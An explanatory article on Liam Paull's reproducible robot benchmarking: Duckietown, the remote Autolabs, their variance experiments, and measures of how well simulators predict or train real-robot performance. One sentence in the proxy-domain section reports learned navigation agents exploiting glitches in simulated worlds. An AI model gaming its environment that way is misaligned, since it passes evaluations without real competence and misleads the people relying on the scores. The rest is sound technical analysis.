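# Liam Paull on reproducible benchmarking and evaluation of robots

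## Why are robot results hard to compare, and what does Paull propose?

Robot benchmarking means running different robot programs on the same task, under the same conditions and with the same scoring rule, so that researchers can tell which works better. Liam Paull, a roboticist, has worked on it with colleagues since the late 2010s. According to Mila's page *Liam Paull*, he is an associate professor at the Université de Montréal, co-leads the Montréal Robotics and Embodied AI Lab and belongs to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. He is also a co-founder and director of the Duckietown Foundation, and most of his benchmarking work uses Duckietown, a miniature town in which small robot cars drive.

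### From a class to a test bed

Duckietown began as a way to teach. In an interview that the project published, Duckietown's *When rubber duckies meet the road* (2022), Paull dates the idea to about 2015, when he, Andrea Censi and a few other young researchers at MIT wanted more teaching experience. Paull was about to take over a self-driving car project there, so they settled on autonomous driving. The class first ran in spring 2016. Its goal, as MIT News reported in *Self-driving cars, meet rubber duckies*, was a fleet of 50 robot taxis that could find their way around a model city with one camera each and no pre-programmed map. Paull already had research in mind: he told MIT News that he hoped for a "common platform and language" on which other researchers could build. (The rubber ducks are passengers, and decoration.)

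The robot is called a Duckiebot. *Duckietown*, the 2017 paper on the platform by Paull, Tani and colleagues, puts the cost of its parts at about $150. The parts are a chassis with two motors, a battery, a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and a fish-eye camera, which is the only sensor. The town costs about $2 per square metre. Builders assemble it from five types of interlocking tile and mark the lanes with tape, solid white on the right and dashed yellow on the left. A written specification fixes the colour and position of the tape so that builders elsewhere can lay the same road.

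The most basic thing a Duckiebot does is keep to its lane, and that job is enough to introduce the vocabulary of the field. The program that turns camera images into wheel commands is the *agent*. The agent in the 2017 paper corrects the image for the lighting, finds the lane markings, projects them onto the ground plane and estimates two numbers: *d*, the robot's sideways distance from the middle of the lane, and *φ*, the angle between its heading and the lane. The steering command is then

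*u* = *k*<sub>d</sub>*d* + *k*<sub>φ</sub>*φ*

where the two *k*'s are constants that set how hard the robot corrects each error. The agent does this ten times a second. On a square track with rounded corners, in normal light, it ran for more than 30 minutes on average before failing and stayed within 15 centimetres of its line.

Another group might train a neural network that turns camera images directly into wheel commands. To find out which agent is better, the two groups need a *benchmark*, which specifies a fixed loop of tiles, a starting position, a level of lighting and a score, such as the distance covered before the robot leaves the road. They could also run both agents in a *simulator*, a program that calculates how the robot would move and draws the picture its camera would take. They would probably also want to measure *generalization*, meaning how well each agent does in conditions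 its developers did not use, such as a different street plan, evening light or a Duckiebot with a weak left motor. The figure of 15 centimetres comes from one track in ordinary light, so it isn't enough to tell which agent is better or how well either one generalizes.

### Why the results resist comparison

The main statement of the problem is *Integrated Benchmarking and Design for Reproducible and Accessible Evaluation of Robotic Agents* (Tani, Daniele and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Paull and twelve co-authors from the IROS robotics conference. It starts from the fact that a robot's many components interact, so testing them separately is a poor guide to how the whole robot performs. The lane keeper's line detector, for example, deliberately lets through some false lines, because Paull and colleagues would rather catch every real marking and leave the next stage, which tolerates outliers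 well, to sort out the false ones. A benchmark that scored the detector alone and penalized each false line could rank it below a stricter detector that makes the robot drive worse.

Robot results are also hard to compare because a robot's actions change what its camera records next, and the camera never captures the whole situation. A Duckiebot that points five degrees off course and drives a metre without correcting ends up almost nine centimetres to one side. Its camera then records an image that a well-centred robot would not have recorded, and its next estimate may be worse. Two agents with equally large errors on separate images can therefore perform very differently on the road, depending on whether their errors cancel or accumulate.

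The place where a robot is tested can also make results hard to compare. Tani and colleagues write that most research on mobile robots happens either in idealized laboratories or in one-off uncontrolled places, and that publications do not necessarily report the specifics on which a result depends. They give no count to support "most". Still, a lane-keeping result could depend on details that hardly anyone would write down, like the position of a lamp or how worn the tyres are.

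Learned agents add another source of variation, unrelated to hardware. Training usually involves random numbers, and a starting value called the seed determines which ones the computer draws. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, with identical settings but a different seed each time. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0016), and a reader could easily have taken the two unlabelled curves for different algorithms. Results also varied with the code used, as three published implementations of the same algorithm, with the same size of network, reached average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the task.

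Tani and colleagues cite this work as evidence that learned systems can vary "dramatically and unpredictably" between seemingly identical environments, but Henderson and colleagues varied the training. The seed has no further effect after training, so their result is a reason to distrust comparisons of learning methods based on a few training runs. It is much less relevant to comparing two trained agents.

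### The older ways of testing

Roboticists had many kinds of tests in 2020, and Tani and colleagues find a fault in each. Annotated datasets test perception. For a lane keeper, that would mean thousands of stored road images, each labeled with the lane's true position. Such a test is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it exactly, but a wrong answer doesn't change what the camera sees next, so errors cannot build up. Tani and colleagues say that dataset scores often do not indicate how an algorithm performs in practice. Researchers who study control often leave out perception instead. They take the robot's position from an external tracking system, so they never learn what their controller does when the position estimate is bad.

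Simulators avoid this split because the whole agent can run in them, from camera to wheels. The objection to them is that it is hard to tell how far the results carry over to the real world. Tani and colleagues still call simulators potentially valuable and include one in their own system.

Large competitions do use real robots. Examples include the DARPA Urban Challenge for self-driving cars, the DARPA Robotics Challenge for humanoids and the Amazon Picking Challenge for robot arms. The paper credits them with massive development in their fields, but criticizes them because entering is expensive and takes a team years of work. This limits which teams get tested, but it doesn't make the entrants' results less trustworthy.

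The closest thing to what Paull and his co-authors wanted was the Robotarium at Georgia Tech. Researchers anywhere can use its website to upload a program for a group of small robots and get back data and video of real robots running it. Maderer (2017), in *Robotarium*, describes a $2.5 million facility that opened that August, with nearly 100 rolling and flying robots in a 725-square-foot room. Tani and colleagues call the approach "very promising" but say that the facility would be difficult to replicate at that price and offers no standardized evaluation.

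The complaint about price applies to the 2017 building, but less to the idea behind it. *The Robotarium* (Pickem, Glotfelter and colleagues, 2016) listed inexpensive replication among the design requirements. The robots cost about $60 each to build, and the first arena was a tabletop of 130 by 90 centimetres with a single webcam above it. For lane keeping, the difference in sensing matters more than price. In that early version the robots carried no distance sensors, and a central server ran the user's program and got every robot's position from the overhead camera. This setup suits research on swarms, but it leaves out the onboard camera that a lane keeper has to work from.

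The complaint about standardized evaluation has held up better. Torbati, Lohiya and colleagues (2023), in *MARBLER*, found that researchers who wanted to test learning algorithms for robot teams on the Robotarium had to create their own tasks and write the low-level control. They knew of only one earlier study that had evaluated deep reinforcement learning there, despite the open access. They supplied five ready-made scenarios, including a warehouse and a pursuit task, and compared four algorithms in four of them, with 100 simulated episodes and 10 real ones for each pairing. This shows that a benchmark can be added to an existing laboratory, but it came six years after the building opened, and for most of that time users had no common task on which to compare learning algorithms.

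### Designing the test along with the robot

Tani and colleagues want roboticists to define the benchmark before they develop the agent. Their model is test-driven development, a software engineering practice in which programmers write a test first and then write code until the code passes. A team building a lane keeper would first write down the road, the starting positions and the score. It would then develop the agent against that description, run it in simulation and on a real Duckiebot, and use the results to improve the agent. The idea had been around Duckietown from the start. *Duckietown*, an account of the 2016 class by Tani, Paull and colleagues, lists test-driven development among the skills that students should learn.

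The results may also lead the team to change the problem definition and the benchmark. A programmer can correct a bad test too, but the analogy with software is looser here because other laboratories also have to be able to use the benchmark. If the scoring rule changes in March, scores from February and April are no longer comparable, and somebody has to rerun the old agents.

To make such repeat runs practical, the paper defines fixed interfaces between the robot, the agent and the benchmark. A robot is anything that takes in motor commands and outputs sensor readings, and an agent is anything that takes in sensor readings and outputs motor commands. A simulator that accepts the same commands and produces the same kind of image can therefore replace the Duckiebot with no change to the agent. The benchmark specifies the environment and receives the robot's positions over time. It computes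 the score from these positions in the same way whether they come from a simulator or from cameras above a real track.

Software is fairly easy to preserve in this scheme, because developers can store an agent together with everything it needs to run. Tani and colleagues concede, however, that "hardware will never be fully reproducible", because motors wear and no two cheap robots are built quite alike. Their answer is to run the agent on several robots, in several copies of the town, and report the average and the spread. They take the idea from the practice of repeating a training run over several seeds. This method favours agents that work even with a weak motor, which is presumably what users want.

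The word "reproducible" covers three separate things in the paper, and the authors regard them as equally important:

- An *experiment* is reproducible if different people, at different times, get similar results.
- An *experimental setup* is reproducible if somebody can build a copy of it elsewhere and get comparable results.
- An *experimental platform* is reproducible if it is relatively easy to replicate, in cost and complexity.

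A laboratory can do well on one of these conditions and badly on another. The Robotarium might return much the same result every time someone uploads a given program, but still require too much money or effort for a university to set up its own. The condition on platforms is about that money and effort rather than results, so the price of a Duckiebot counts as a scientific matter in this argument.

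"Similar" and "comparable" have no set threshold, and how much variation a test can tolerate depends on the difference it has to detect. Suppose that one lane-keeping agent strays a centimetre less than another on average, and that each agent's results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. With *n* runs per agent, the standard error of the difference is 3√(2/*n*) centimetres. Each agent needs 72 runs for the one-centimetre advantage to equal two standard errors. If the standard deviation falls to 1 centimetre, 8 runs are enough. A laboratory with little variation can therefore compare agents in fewer runs, so the measured spread of results in the Duckietown Autolabs, the remote laboratories that the group built on this plan, matters as much as their design.

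### How strong the claim is

Tani and colleagues argue in their conclusion that robotics needs stronger efforts towards reproducible research, and that this means considering evaluation "in equal terms as the algorithms themselves". In other words, the test deserves as much design work as the algorithm being tested. The paper has thirteen authors and does not show who contributed which part of this argument.

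In Robohub's podcast interview *Duckietown Competition Spotlight with Dr Liam Paull* (2022), Paull said that a lot of robot research takes place in one laboratory with a very specific setup and is hard to reproduce. Duckietown's founders, he said, wanted an accessible, standardized platform on which they could compare many kinds of algorithm fairly. He also said that "robotics should involve a robot". He explained that when people put learning algorithms on real machines, details they had not thought about turn out to have a big effect, such as system delays, out-of-step signals, friction and wheel slip.

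In *The AI Driving Olympics*, a 2019 paper on the competition held in Duckietown, Censi, Paull and colleagues wrote that the ability of deep learning and reinforcement learning to outperform traditional methods on physical robots "remains largely unproven". They added that it was unclear how well learned solutions would transfer from simplified environments to the real world.

No direct statement by Paull has been found that nobody should believe a robot generalizes until it has passed standardized tests in the real world. That claim is an inference from these statements. The 2020 design does not depend on it, since it accepts simulation and recorded data as forms of evaluation alongside physical trials. Reproducibility alone also does not show that a robot generalizes. A hundred laboratories could agree to the millimetre on how an agent drives around one loop of tape and foam, and still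 not know how it would drive on a different loop.

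## How does the Duckietown Autolab test a robot, and how repeatable are its results?

Tani and colleagues turned their plan into a working system, DUCKIENet (the Decentralized Urban Collaborative Benchmarking Environment Network). A *Challenges server* stores the agents, benchmarks and results, and assigns jobs. Ordinary computers run the simulations. Physical tests take place in a *Duckietown Autolab*, a Duckietown with a tracking system, a set of Duckiebots and a human operator. The group built two Autolabs, one at ETH Zürich and one at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

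*Accessible Interfaces for the Development and Deployment of Robotic Platforms* (Daniele, 2023), a doctoral thesis with Paull on its committee, describes the system in detail. Daniele was second author of the 2020 paper, and the thesis covers the same experiments and adds no new data.

### Two interfaces

The agent and the robot exchange only sensor readings and motor commands, so a developer can debug a lane-keeping program in simulation and then send the same program to an Autolab. This shared interface ensures that simulated images have the right format, but not that they look like the real road. The simulator also works with OpenAI Gym, a standard interface for reinforcement learning, and developers can set its speed to shorten training.

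The second interface separates the benchmark from the infrastructure that runs it, which may be a simulator or an Autolab. The benchmark supplies a map in a standard format, the behaviour of any other vehicles and the scoring rule, and the same scoring code works in both settings. The interface hides a difference in how the robot's position is obtained. A simulator computes it exactly, while an Autolab estimates it from cameras, so any tracking error affects the score.

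The designer of a benchmark can score any property of the recorded trajectories. If there are several scores, the designer ranks them by priority and sets a tolerance for each. A lane-following benchmark might rank agents first by distance, and by how well they kept to the centre only if their distances were nearly equal.

### Freezing the software, sampling the hardware

An agent depends on code that its developer didn't write, including libraries and an operating system. Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of a program, preserves the developer's own code, but a library can still change, and the agent may then behave differently or fail to start. DUCKIENet therefore stores each agent and benchmark in a *container*, a package that holds a program together with everything it needs to run. Daniele expects this to give perfect software reproducibility for five to ten years, until newer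 versions of Docker, the container software, can no longer easily run the old containers.

A Docker version change temporarily broke the organizers' setup in the middle of the first AI Driving Olympics (AI-DO), the Duckietown competition, in 2018. For a similar reason, the designers avoided tying stored agents to ROS, the most popular robotics framework. The components exchange messages in a simple, long-established format, and a separate program, called a bridge, translates for ROS. If roboticists move to another framework, somebody can write a new bridge without changing the old agents.

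Nobody can freeze a motor in this way, so the designers plan to test on a sample of robots and laboratories. An agent tuned on a single reference robot might also depend on that robot's particular faults. Over the years, an Autolab's operators will replace wheels, batteries and whole robots, but the stored agents stay the same. The operators can therefore check for hardware changes by rerunning an old agent on the current robots and comparing its score with the earlier one. A clear change in score would have to come from the robots or the laboratory.

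### What happens to a submission

A developer whose lane-keeping program works in simulation packs it into a container and sends it to the Challenges server. The benchmark's designer may require the program to pass a simulated test before it runs on a robot.

One example is *aido5-LFV-real-validation*, a real-robot challenge from Duckietown's 2020 competition, in which the task was to follow a lane with other vehicles on the road. In simulation, an agent needed a distance score of at least 0.2 and had to do at least as well as a reference agent labeled "straight", which presumably just drove straight ahead. It then had to meet the same two conditions on a real robot on a road without traffic. The distance threshold would keep out broken agents but let through many poor ones, because an agent could meet it by covering a single tile. The server counts distance in whole tiles, and Duckietown's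 published leaderboards show it in steps of 0.62.

In practice, the shortage of robot time could be a stricter filter. For the second competition, in May 2019, the organizers wrote in Duckietown's *AI-DO Robotarium Evaluations Underway* that real-robot evaluations were limited, and that they would serve users in turn and aimed to test the top ten from each simulated challenge. That edition drew about as many submissions as the first, which had over 1,600 according to Duckietown, so most of them cannot have been tested on a real robot.

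Once an agent qualifies, its job waits on the server until an Autolab asks for work. As Daniele describes it, the test then goes like this:

1. The Autolab checks the robot's assembly, calibration, sensing, motors, power and memory against the specification that came with the job.
2. The robots take their starting positions. The robot under test receives the submitted agent, and any others on the road receive baseline agents, which are standard programs that the organizers supply. The tracking system gives each robot an ID and confirms where it is.
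3. If the lighting and the network are normal, a signal starts all the robots together. The run ends when a robot leaves the road, stays still for too long (which counts as a crash) or reaches the time limit.
4. The Autolab checks that it has stored the data intact and that nothing spoiled the run, such as a sudden change in the light. A run that fails this check doesn't count as successful.
5. The server calculates the scores and sends the developer a report with the underlying data. The report identifies the laboratory, the operator and the result of the hardware check, and it can include a comparison with baseline agents.

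In the 2020 traffic challenge, each submission was run three times on hardware, and each run needed two Duckiebots. The scores were medians, which limits the effect of one unusual run. They measured survival time, deviation from the centre line, time spent outside the permitted lane, and distance along the lane, which did not increase when a robot drove in circles.

### How the laboratory tracks the robot

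The tracking relies on *watchtowers*, posts that carry the same kind of camera and computer as a Duckiebot. Each one covers a small area, and their overlapping views together cover every road. They detect *AprilTags*, printed square patterns similar to simple QR codes. Software can work out a tag's distance and angle from how it appears in an image.

Each Duckiebot in an Autolab carries an upward-facing tag, and the staff fix other tags to the road as reference points. When a watchtower's camera captures a robot's tag, the software uses the reference points to convert the tag's position relative to the camera into a position on the map. The Duckiebots' own cameras also detect tags, such as those on traffic signs. The software then combines all these detections, over time and across cameras, to estimate each robot's path. In 2019 this processing happened after the run. The steps in Duckietown's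 *aido2-LF-real-validation*, that year's lane-following challenge, include extracting the tags from the recordings and making videos from the robots and the watchtowers.

Cheap cameras and a method that needs no special motion-capture equipment help keep an Autolab affordable. But Daniele gives no figure for the tracking accuracy in the account of the experiments, which matters when the results are a few centimetres. A reference tag one centimetre out of place could shift the measured paths nearby, and a centred robot would then appear to drive off-centre every time.

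### The person in the room

The Autolab automates much of the procedure, but it still needs an operator. Daniele says the operator's jobs still included resetting experiments and charging the robots. The robots had special charging hardware, and the designers called the system automatic, but the list of the operator's jobs puts quotation marks around the "auto" in auto-charging. VentureBeat reported in September 2020 that the Autolab was otherwise autonomous.

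The operator works from a screen that shows live camera views, a map, and readings of network delay and room lighting. They can also use it to start a job with a few clicks and control the lights. The developer can be on another continent, but somebody has to be near the robots, so an Autolab requires a person's time as well as cheap parts.

### Three experiments with one lane keeper

To test the system, the group ran the same agent in all three experiments. It was Duckietown's standard lane follower, a conventional program with no claim to be the best. They compared its paths with two measures:

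- *Mean position deviation* is the robot's sideways distance from the centre of the lane at a given point on the route, averaged over a set of runs.
- *Mean orientation deviation* is the corresponding average for the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the lane.

For each set of runs, they then calculated an average and a standard deviation along the route. Daniele reports these standard deviations:

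| What varied | Runs | Position | Heading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing: one robot in one laboratory | 9 | 1.3 cm | 2.8° |
| The robot: three robots in one laboratory | 9 (3 per robot) | 3.4 cm | 5.2° |
| The laboratory: Zürich and Chicago | 12 in total | 2.5 cm | 3.9° |

Taken literally, the definition behind these numbers averages the runs first and then measures how that average changes along the road. An agent that cut every corner would then get a large standard deviation even if its runs were identical. Daniele interprets the figures as variation in performance between runs. The calculations below are based on this reading and don't hold if the literal one is right.

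On that understanding, the result for a single robot is good. With a standard deviation of 1.3 centimetres, about 14 runs per agent are enough to detect a one-centimetre advantage at two standard errors. A laboratory could complete those runs in about a day.

The second experiment is less comfortable. Its 3.4 centimetres includes both the variation from run to run and the differences between robots. As a rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suppose that these two sources are independent, so that their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add. The contribution of the robots is then

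√(3.4² − 1.3²) ≈ 3.1 cm

or about 85% of the variance in position. The same calculation for heading gives 4.4 degrees, or about 71%. Which Duckiebot an agent happens to get therefore matters more than which run.

If two groups compare agents by each testing their own on their own Duckiebot, extra runs will average out the run-to-run variation but not the difference between the robots. By the same rough arithmetic, that difference has a standard deviation of 3.1 × √2, or about 4.4 centimetres, and would easily hide a one-centimetre advantage. It is much better to run both agents on the same robots. A Duckiebot that pulls to the left will then pull both agents to the left, and most of the effect cancels. It won't cancel if one agent copes with the pull better than the other, but then the developers have learned something useful about the agents.

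### Is the variance low?

Tani and colleagues conclude that there is "low variance across different robot hardware and across different remote labs". The measurements give this some support, but the sample is very small, especially for robots. Three robots provide little evidence of how much Duckiebots vary in general. Assuming a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it. For the estimate of 3.1 centimetres, that is roughly 1.6 to 20 centimetres. The upper end is implausible for a robot that stays on a miniature road, but the experiment can't rule out a spread well above 3.1 centimetres.

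The comparison between laboratories is harder to interpret. Zürich and Chicago had different operators, infrastructure and robots, apparently one robot each. If so, the 2.5 centimetres includes a difference between two robots as well as any difference between the two laboratories. It is lower than the 3.4 centimetres for three robots in one laboratory, most likely by chance, since changing the laboratory as well would not make a robot more consistent. The two robots may have happened to be similar, and two robots tend to produce less spread than three. A robot's bias and a tracking error might also have partly cancelled. To separate these effects, the group would have had to run several robots in each laboratory or ship one robot from one laboratory to the other.

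The choice of agent also made a good result more likely. Daniele expected the baseline to behave repeatably because its robustness was already established. An agent that occasionally mistakes a reflection for a lane marking could vary far more between runs on the same equipment, which would make a nine-run test much less informative.

The published experiments tested only one agent, which is the most important omission for a benchmark because they couldn't show whether two laboratories would rank agents in the same order. The laboratories' measurements could differ by three centimetres for every agent and still produce the same ranking. They could also match closely for the standard lane follower but differ on which of two learned agents is better, for instance because one is sensitive to the lighting in Chicago. Running five or six agents in both laboratories and comparing the rankings would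 have tested this directly.

Daniele also acknowledges that the scenarios were simple and the measures covered a single robot, although Duckietown can stage traffic, intersections and groups of cooperating robots. The group did not analyse what happens if an operator sets up the wrong map or a tracking camera develops a fault. Daniele calls this analysis necessary for widespread adoption, since other laboratories would need equipment that can diagnose its own errors.

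### What became of the Autolabs

Sampling laboratories around the world requires a fair number of them, but the published accounts name only two Autolabs, in Zürich and Chicago. Later announcements mention "Autolabs" without giving a number or locations, so there may have been others, but no evidence of a third has been found.

The clearest evidence that the Autolabs were used comes from the AI Driving Olympics. Duckietown's *Join the AI Driving Olympics, 6th edition, starting now!* (2021) announced four driving challenges, three with a hardware part. The organizers planned to run the submissions that did best in simulation in Autolabs, and to admit the agents that scored best there to the finals. This is the last edition on record. Duckietown's later retrospective, *Towards Autonomous Driving with Small-Scale Cars*, dates the competition to 2018–2021 and credits it with the development of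 the Challenges server and the Autolabs.

Students later used the server for coursework. In June 2026 its home page listed 1,557 users, 28,430 submissions and 203,620 evaluation jobs. Duckietown does not separate simulated jobs from those run on real robots, so we can't tell from these totals how many jobs the Autolabs ran. The great majority were probably simulations, given the queue for robots in 2019. The competition challenges listed on the page were closed, and the only challenges open to new submissions were exercises from a 2022 online course, on topics such as lane following, object detection and route planning.

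The current manual describes a narrower service than the 2020 paper does. In Duckietown's *Evaluated Challenges*, learners can evaluate an agent on their own computer or on the server, and both options give scores and a visualization of the agent's behaviour in simulation. According to an April 2025 notice, the server is under maintenance during a move to a new simulation environment. The manual describes no option to run the agent on a real robot, and course authors cannot yet create their own challenges.

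It is unclear whether an Autolab would still accept a submission in 2026. No announcement of a closure has turned up, but neither has any record of a remote evaluation on a real robot after the 2021 competition.

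## When can a simulator stand in for a test on a real robot?

Many Duckietown agents get their scores in a simulator rather than in an Autolab. In *On Assessing the Usefulness of Proxy Domains*, Courchesne, Censi and Paull (2021) asked how to judge the usefulness of such scores. They call the setting where the agent is ultimately meant to work the *target domain*, and anything that replaces it during development a *proxy domain*. The proxy is usually a simulator, but it can also be a simpler physical setting, such as Duckietown when the aim is to build a full-sized car.

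Researchers use proxies both to predict how agents will perform in the target domain and to train agents that will work there. Courchesne and colleagues think people often confuse these two uses, and they propose a separate measure for each.

### Why not compare the camera images?

Courchesne and colleagues reject judging a simulator by starting a real and a simulated Duckiebot in the same place, sending both the same wheel commands and measuring how much their camera images differ. One of their reasons is that the resulting number mixes different kinds of error. If the simulated motors are slightly too strong, the two robots soon end up in different places, and their images differ even if the simulator draws the road perfectly.

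Comparing simulated and real images also ignores the task. A simulator with the wrong wallpaper behind the road would score poorly, even though a lane keeper that uses only the tape would drive just as well in it. The simulator has to be accurate only about what matters for the task. The difference between two images also doesn't measure how much an agent could learn from the simulated one.

### Comparing the order of the agents

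For prediction, Courchesne and colleagues compare results instead of images. Their preferred measure, the Proxy Relative Predictivity Value (PRPV), uses only the order of the agents. Adding up the differences between each agent's simulated and real scores would require them, when there are several metrics, to decide how to weight seconds of driving against metres.

To calculate it, take every pair of agents *i* and *j* and compare their simulated results. Enter 1 if *i* is better, 0 if *i* is worse, and 0.5 if the two are incomparable, meaning that each is ahead on a different metric. Do the same with the real results. Then add up the absolute differences between the two sets of entries:

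PRPV = Σ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> |*a*<sub>*ij*</sub>(simulated) − *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>(real)|

Zero is a perfect result, so a lower "value" is better. Here is an invented example with three lane keepers, using distance and survival time:

| Agent | Real robot | Simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 m, 60 s | 10 m, 40 s |
| B | 9 m, 50 s | 13 m, 60 s |
| C | 5 m, 30 s | 7 m, 45 s |

On the real road, A beats B, and both beat C. In the simulator, B beats A. The sum counts each pair twice, once from each side, so for A and B one entry changes from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1, which adds 2. A and C become incomparable in the simulator because A drives further but C survives longer. Both of their entries change by 0.5, which adds 1. B still beats C, which adds nothing, so the PRPV is 3. The worst possible value for *K* agents is *K*(*K* − 1), which is 6 here.

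### Tuning the simulator

Courchesne and colleagues tried the measure on ten lane followers from the AI Driving Olympics, using the competition's real-robot results. Each run used a map of 3 by 3 tiles and lasted 60 seconds or until the robot crashed. The metrics were again distance along the lane and survival time, averaged over several runs. The group then varied four simulator settings: wheel trim (which makes a robot pull to one side), the delay before a command takes effect, camera blur and the camera's downward angle.

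Trim is a good test of the measure because its correct value is known. Operators calibrate a real Duckiebot to drive straight, so the simulated trim should be zero. Over a range from −0.3 to 0.3, the PRPV was best at zero and got steadily worse on either side. The group tried three values for each of the other settings. The competition's delay of 50 milliseconds and its camera angle both scored well, but the simulator predicted better with less blur than the organizers had used.

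The blur result is only a suggestion, since nobody had an independent measurement of the right value. Courchesne and colleagues also used the same ten agents to choose the setting and to judge it. A developer who tunes a simulator this way should check it on agents not used in the tuning, and they describe no such check.

### A poor predictor can be a good teacher

The second measure, the Proxy Learning Value (PLV), is the number of real-world samples that a simulator saves. To find it, researchers train one agent entirely on real data until it stops improving, and count the samples. They then train another in the simulator first, and count how many real samples it needs to do equally well.

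The experiment used a neural network that learned to imitate an expert driver. Its score was the number of seconds it drove, up to 60, minus one for every second with one wheel outside the lane and two for every second with both outside. With real data alone, it levelled off at about 55 after 9,000 samples. The group then repeated the training after a start in three simulators that differed in the angle of the camera:

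| Pre-training | Score before any real training | Real samples needed | Real samples saved (PLV) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 9,000 | none |
| Camera at 3° | 4.0 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Camera at 19° | 47.4 | 250 | 8,750 |
| Camera at 35° | 5.4 | 750 | 8,250 |

After pre-training with the camera angled at 3 or 35 degrees, the network could hardly drive the real robot, but it still needed only about a tenth as much real data. Presumably most of what it had learned carried over, such as what lane markings look like and which way to steer when they drift to one side. The markings were in the wrong part of the picture, and a few hundred real images could correct that. In a test the agent gets no chance to adjust, so the same error in the camera angle can ruin its score.

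Courchesne and colleagues report one number per camera angle, with no measure of spread. Henderson and colleagues showed that training runs can differ a lot with the random seed, so the difference between 750 and 1,000 samples may be due to chance. The drop from 9,000 to 1,000 is much harder to explain that way. Courchesne and colleagues also infer from the badly wrong camera angles in two of these simulators that they were poor predictors, but give no PRPV alongside the training results.

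### What the ranking depends on

Courchesne and colleagues argue that a PRPV depends on the task but not on the agent. The calculation uses only the agents' results, but testing a different set of agents could give a different PRPV. For example, a simulator might leave out wheel slip, one of the missing features they mention. It might then rank ten cautious drivers correctly but give a high score to an eleventh that takes corners fast and skids off the real road.

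Simulator results are most likely to be misleading for agents that learned in the simulator, because they may come to depend on its errors. Courchesne and colleagues cite Kadian and colleagues, who found that learned visual navigation agents were exploiting glitches in the simulated world.

The ranking from real robots contains errors too. The Autolab experiments showed that Duckiebots differ from one another, so two similar agents could swap places because of the robots they ran on. The PRPV would count that swap as the simulator's error. It would also add the same 2 points for misordering two nearly equal agents as for misordering the best and the worst.

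A developer needs real runs to calculate a PRPV, so the simulator saves robot time only if the developer checks it once and then relies on it for many later agents that the check did not include.

### Do newer simulators predict better?

Most recent work on this question concerns robot arms and generalist policies (*policy* is the field's usual word for an agent). A generalist policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the tape into the container", and its developers want it to handle many tasks and rooms.

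In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a few minutes of video of a real scene into a simulated copy, with less than 20 minutes of human work. They copied six scenes from two universities and ran each policy 50 times in each copy and 20 times in the real scene. The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) and was 0.81 in the worst scene. The simulated scores also had a correlation of 0.98 with scores from RoboArena, which tests policies on real robots in many laboratories. Libero, an older simulated benchmark, predicted real performance much less well. Nearly every policy succeeded there 90 to 95% of the time, although the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots.

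At first, the simulated scores from PolaRiS agreed too weakly with the real ones to rank the policies. Jain and colleagues therefore trained every policy a little more, with 10% simulated data from 15 other scenes. As a result, the policy scored in simulation differs slightly from the original.

They also looked for the cause of the problem by running one policy with only part of the simulation. The policy did as well as before with real images and simulated motion, but its performance fell by about 25% with simulated images and real motion. After the extra training, though, even scenes without textures gave fairly good agreement, although realistic scenes gave the best. How much a visual error matters depends on the policy, so comparing images isn't enough to score a simulator.

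Researchers at NVIDIA proposed in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) that benchmarks should measure how closely simulated and real performance agree. In *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), they then built 120 simulated tasks and tested policies trained only on real data. The best policy succeeded in 28% of its runs. Four of the policies also had RoboArena ratings, and both benchmarks ranked them in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.00. A random ordering of four policies would match once in 24 times, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The ordinary correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.68.

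The simulator in *RoboWorld* (2026) is a neural network that generates video of what the robot's cameras would record. Its results for eight policies had a rank correlation of 0.970 with those from RoboArena, and the agreement improved as the number of trials increased.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three other simulators directly and found weaker results. It tested five policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. Training the policies on ten simulated demonstrations per task raised REALM's correlation to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations, the policies' weak points in simulation matched those on the real robot less well than with no extra training.

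VLA-Arena's results varied widely around its average. When the experimenters reworded the instructions, it put all five policies in the right order, so its PRPV would be 0. When they changed the lighting or blurred the picture, it put five of the ten pairs in the wrong order, which would be a PRPV of 10 out of 20, the average result of guessing. The simulator and the policies were the same both times, which supports the view of Courchesne and colleagues that a simulator's value depends on the task. But some of the disagreement may come from the real tests. Each policy had about 45 real runs for each kind of change, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

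### Many simulated trials and a few real ones

A simulator can rank policies correctly even when its success rates are wrong. In *DREAM* (2026), three policies ranked in the same order in simulation as on the robot in both tasks, but the simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. A few real trials can correct this kind of error.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, worked out how to estimate a policy's real performance from both simulated and real trials, with statistical guarantees. They pair each real trial with a simulated one that has the same object and starting position. In its simplest form, their estimate is the average score in a large set of simulated trials, plus the average of (real score − simulated score) over the pairs. For example, if a policy scores 70% over 700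 simulated objects, and the real robot scores 10 points lower than its simulation on average over 60 pairs, the estimate is 60%.

The method removes the simulator's average error, however large it is. It saves real trials only if the gap between the real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. As a rough guide, if both kinds of score have variance *σ*² and their correlation is *ρ*, the variance of the gap is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), which is smaller than *σ*² only when *ρ* is above 0.5.

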